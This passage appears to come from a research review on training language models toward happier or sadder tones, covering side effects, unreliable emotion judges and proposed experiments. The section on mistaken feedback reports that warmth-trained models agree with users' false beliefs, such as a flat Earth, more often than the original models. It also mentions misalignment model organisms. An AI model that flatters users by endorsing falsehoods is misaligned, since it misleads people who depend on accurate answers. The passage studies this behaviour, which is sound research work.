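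The side effects of a given change in tone can vary greatly between methods. *Model Surgery* (2024) compared two ways of making Llama-2-7B respond more positively to gloomy inputs. Fine-tuning raised the share of positive replies from 36.4% to 56.8%, but lowered an average score for general ability from 35.9 to 20.4. Directly editing selected weights gave 54.8% positive replies and an ability score of 34.0. Kim's training for emotional targets left broad knowledge scores unchanged, but a judge model rated the answers as less relevant than prompted ones (3.11 compared with 3.68 out of 5) and slightly less fluent.

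### Can the judges recognize a mood?

Errors by an automatic judge can distort the measured shifts. Suppose a classifier labels 85% of happy answers as happy, and also 15% of the rest. A true rise of 20 percentage points in happy answers then appears as a rise of 14 points, because 20 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 14. If the error rates are the same for prompted and trained answers, both shifts shrink by the same factor and the share recovered doesn't change. The share becomes misleading if the classifier detects the obvious sadness of prompted answers but misses a subtler sadness in trained ones.

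Classifiers miss some emotions more than others. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) steered a Llama-3 model towards six emotions and had 190 people rate its texts from 0 to 7. At the strongest setting, people's anger ratings for the texts steered towards anger rose from 0.91 to 3.10. On the same texts, the anger score from a classifier with a reported accuracy of 66% rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score rose from 0.2 to over 0.5.

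People's joy ratings peaked at 4.63 just below the strongest setting and fell to 3.83 at the strongest, where the classifier's score was near its maximum. A trainer relying on the classifier could keep increasing the strength after readers had begun to see less joy.

Testing a model with a scorer that wasn't used in training helps rule out the possibility that it only learned the training scorer's quirks. When Kim rescored the answers with a second scorer, the trained model was still closer to the target than prompting, with an average distance of 0.097 compared with 0.163. But both scorers were trained on EmoBank, a collection of human ratings, and could share its biases. Kim and Khalid point out that their own study had no human readers to confirm that the intended intensity came across.

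Ibrahim and colleagues measured warmth with a method further removed from their training data. They used GPT-2, a small older model, to calculate how much more likely each answer was after words such as "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". On 1,500 held-out prompts, warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the training data, then levelled off. Human raters also found the trained models' answers warmer. A twin test could combine a measure like this with people's ratings of a smaller sample.

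### Accepting mistaken feedback

A model that follows feedback well may also follow feedback that is wrong. The best evidence on tone comes from the warmth study, in which Ibrahim and colleagues added false beliefs to factual questions, such as "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Both the original and warm models made more errors on these questions, but the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. When the questions also expressed emotion, the difference was 12.1 points.

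When users sounded sad but stated no false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the original models', compared with 7.43 points higher on plain questions. In an example that does include a false belief, a user who feels down about everything suggests that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects this, while the warm model sympathizes and agrees.

These errors occurred in answers given after training, so they don't show what happens when a mistaken comment is used to train the model. Chen and colleagues' code experiment is more relevant because training on revisions based on machine-written comments, some of them mistaken, left the model no better than before. Tayal and colleagues note in their survey that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the writer's blind spots.

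Self-distillation could be particularly vulnerable to false corrections, because the model that reads the reply also supplies the training target. If training on "be happier" makes a model more agreeable, a later false correction such as "No, it's London" might shift its probabilities further towards London, and the next update would train that error into the weights. No experiment described here tests this sequence, but a trainer could check for it before the second round of training by giving each twin the same false corrections and measuring how much more probable the wrong answer becomes.

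### The closest experiments so far

No published study appears to have run the full twin test on "be happier" and "be sadder". The nearest equivalent is Ibrahim and colleagues' study, which trained warm and cold models from the same conversations and compared them on the same questions. However, the researchers requested concise, direct text without emotional language for the cold rewrites, so "cold" is closer to "stop being warm" than to "be sadder". Their rewriting instructions were also many lines long, so the study doesn't show what a two-word command would do.

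Other experiments each cover part of the design. Kleine Buening and colleagues' style training and Geng and colleagues' heading experiment covered opposite directions, but not for mood. *Model Surgery* also edited its model in the opposite direction, raising negative replies from 63.7% to 77.6%, but it found the directions from labelled emotional texts rather than from a sentence of feedback. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned copies of seven models on opposite answers to the same personality questionnaires, for traits such as narcissism.

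Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. One of Kim's training runs on an 8-billion-parameter model took 25 to 40 minutes on a single H100 chip. At that rate, three runs for each of three commands would take at most six hours in total, excluding data preparation. Human ratings would cost more, but Diallo and colleagues paid their 190 raters £7.50 each, or about £1,400 in total.
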